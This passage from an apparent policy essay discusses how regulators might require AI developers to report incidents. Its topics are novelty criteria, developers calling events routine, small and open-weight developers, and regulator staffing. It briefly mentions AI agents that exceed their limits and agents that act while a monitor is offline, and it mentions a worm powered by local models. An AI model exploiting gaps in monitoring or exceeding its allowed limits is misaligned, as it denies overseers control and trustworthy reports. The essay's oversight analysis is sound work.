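A national regulator that wants to learn about new failure modes has more reason to ask about surprises than a body deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Gomez and colleagues, whose framework is for the international decision, considered 27 possible criteria for escalating an incident and rejected novelty as a criterion of its own, judging it "not independently sufficient". A harmless surprise at one company rarely needs an international response.

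Other fields use novelty to decide what must be reported, usually together with a second condition. The FDA, for example, requires that an unexpected drug reaction also be serious. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must notify the WHO of an event that meets at least two of four criteria, one of which is that the event is unusual or unexpected. For AI, the second condition could be that a safeguard failed or an agent exceeded its limits. Developers would then not have to report behavior that is only novel, such as a model inventing an odd style of poetry.

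The developer has to make the first judgment, because only its staff see the event in time. But it has a motive to call the event routine, and companies do exploit reporting exemptions. Wei and Heim describe research by Kesari on state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Some companies didn't report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

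A regulator could limit this discretion by treating every event as new unless the developer can name the listed failure mode it matches. The match should cover the behaviour of each component involved. "Monitor offline" would account for the monitor in the 12 events but not for the agents that waited, so those events would count as new. Under Ortega's proposal, a developer would compare events with another fixed reference, the safety claims it had written before release.

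Cautious lawyers might call almost every incident new, and the regulator could end up with mostly uninformative reports, as the FDA did with drug trials. The duty limits this problem by requiring a full account of only the first case of each kind. The regulator could also reclassify a report as routine and publish its reasons. Disputes would be frequent at first, but each decision would make later ones easier.

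### Small developers and open models

Even a small frontier developer has paid for an enormous amount of computing. SB 53 already requires incident reports from all frontier developers, including those with annual revenue below $500 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The fines the article describes apply only to large developers.

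Much of the work under a combined duty would grow with the number of events. A developer with 20 routine events and one new one in a quarter would write only one component-level report. The fixed costs are harder to reduce, because even a small company needs monitors, secure logs and someone who understands the codes. Gailmard and colleagues would adjust reporting duties to an organisation's size, technical skill and access to a model's outputs. DORA exempts the smallest firms from the rule on recurring incidents. A regulator could similarly accept annual counts from small developers, but it should still require prompt reports of severe and new events, because a company's size has little effect on how dangerous it would be if its agents escaped.

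A shared form would help more than an exemption. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements across 22 American federal agencies, some of them duplicates. AI developers could soon face separate forms in California, New York and the EU. CSET recommends exploring automated data collection, and Matias and Zhang call for infrastructure that reduces the burden of reporting.

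Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a more serious difficulty. Their developers can't see what happens on other people's computers, so they can't count incidents or keep logs. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to the companies that deploy models and build agents on them. They also argue that a threshold based on training compute can't account for agents, and that the law should consider an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it operates. As an example of the risk, they cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next. A duty on frontier developers alone would not cover whoever released such a worm.

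### Would the authority have the staff?

If every quarter at ten developers were like the one in the example, the regulator would receive 280 component-level reports a year, compared with the 165 event reports that the NRC screened for 2024. At two working days each, reading them would take about two and a half full-time staff. Reading 40 sampled descriptions from each developer every quarter, at 15 minutes each, would take another 400 hours a year. These times are guesses, and AI incidents may take longer to assess than familiar reactor faults, but three times as many staff would still be a small office.

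Finding people who can do the work is harder. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a $10 million budget for 2024, while Anthropic received $4 billion from Amazon alone. Some experts have moved into government. Michael Chen, for example, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services.

Gailmard and colleagues suggest that universities could supply some of the missing expertise. After a worm disrupted the early internet in 1988, the Defense Department's research agency worked with Carnegie Mellon University to set up a response centre, which has since helped coordinate the response to thousands of software flaws. In 1998, academic medical researchers began a project called RADAR, which found harmful reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants faster than the FDA did alone.

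Outside investigators need independence as well as skill. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). The state's expert panel suggests that officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them. The same arrangement would suit incident investigations.

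An understaffed regulator would probably cut the random samples first, because nobody outside it would notice. In the example, reading 10 descriptions instead of 40 would save the regulator seven and a half hours per developer each quarter, but it would lower the chance of finding at least one of the 12 misfiled events from 72% to 26%.
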